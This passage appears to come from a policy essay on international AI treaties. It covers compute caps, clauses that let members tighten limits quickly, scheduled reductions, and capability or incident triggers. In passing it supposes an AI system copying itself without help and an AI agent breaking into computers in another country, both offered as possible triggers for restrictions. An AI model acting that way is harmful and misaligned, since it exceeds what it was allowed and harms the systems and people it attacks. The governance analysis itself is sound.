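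Finke's plan is weakest when members disagree, because a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and wait. If the cap instead continued until all members agreed to relax it, waiting would achieve nothing, but governments would be more reluctant to sign. The cap would also need adjusting over time. With the threefold yearly improvement in methods, a limit left unchanged for five years would allow 3^5, or 243, times as much as it did at the start.

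### Clauses that allow fast tightening

The most useful clause would let members change thresholds without ratifying a new treaty, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals it already covers. MIRI's version of this clause would let the head of a new agency change a training threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it, by majority vote if necessary. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto changes proposed by the technical staff. Great powers would find an agreement with this veto easier to accept, but either country could use it to block a stricter limit.

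National law would also have to change along with the agreement. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its computation thresholds without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The United States might have more difficulty. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce decisions about the pesticide methyl bromide that the Montreal Protocol's members had made after ratification. If Congress wrote a training limit into law as a fixed number, an international body could not change it for American companies. Congress would have to give a regulator the power to update it.

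Fixed review dates would stop governments from putting off the question indefinitely. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for a conference every three years, though they say this may be too slow. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years. But reviews alone may achieve little, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, unless there are consequences when members fail to agree.

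One solution is to schedule the tightening in advance. A cap of 10^27 operations that fell by two thirds each year would reach about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two, roughly offsetting the improvement in methods. The cap would keep falling unless members agreed to stop it, so they would not need a new agreement for each reduction. This would be especially useful between two countries, where neither can outvote the other.

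Unlike a schedule, triggers could respond to unforeseen events. Finke suggests that restrictions could depend on capabilities, such as whether a system can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. This would address the danger more directly than counting operations, but governments would need tests that companies couldn't game. METR's difficulty in measuring the newest models suggests that such tests will be hard to maintain.

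An incident, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in another country, could also be a trigger. But if reporting an incident automatically restricted a country's own developers, its government would have a strong reason to call the incident minor. It might be better for a report to trigger an urgent meeting and a joint investigation, and for limits to follow only if investigators confirmed a serious failure.

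Clauses like these are hard to add to a shallow agreement without making it deeper. A government that opposes limits today will also oppose a schedule that imposes them next year, if it expects the schedule to hold. Fearon's model implies that such a government would bargain over the schedule almost as hard as over the limits. Negotiators could probably agree more quickly on review dates and urgent meetings, because these leave each government free to refuse the next step.
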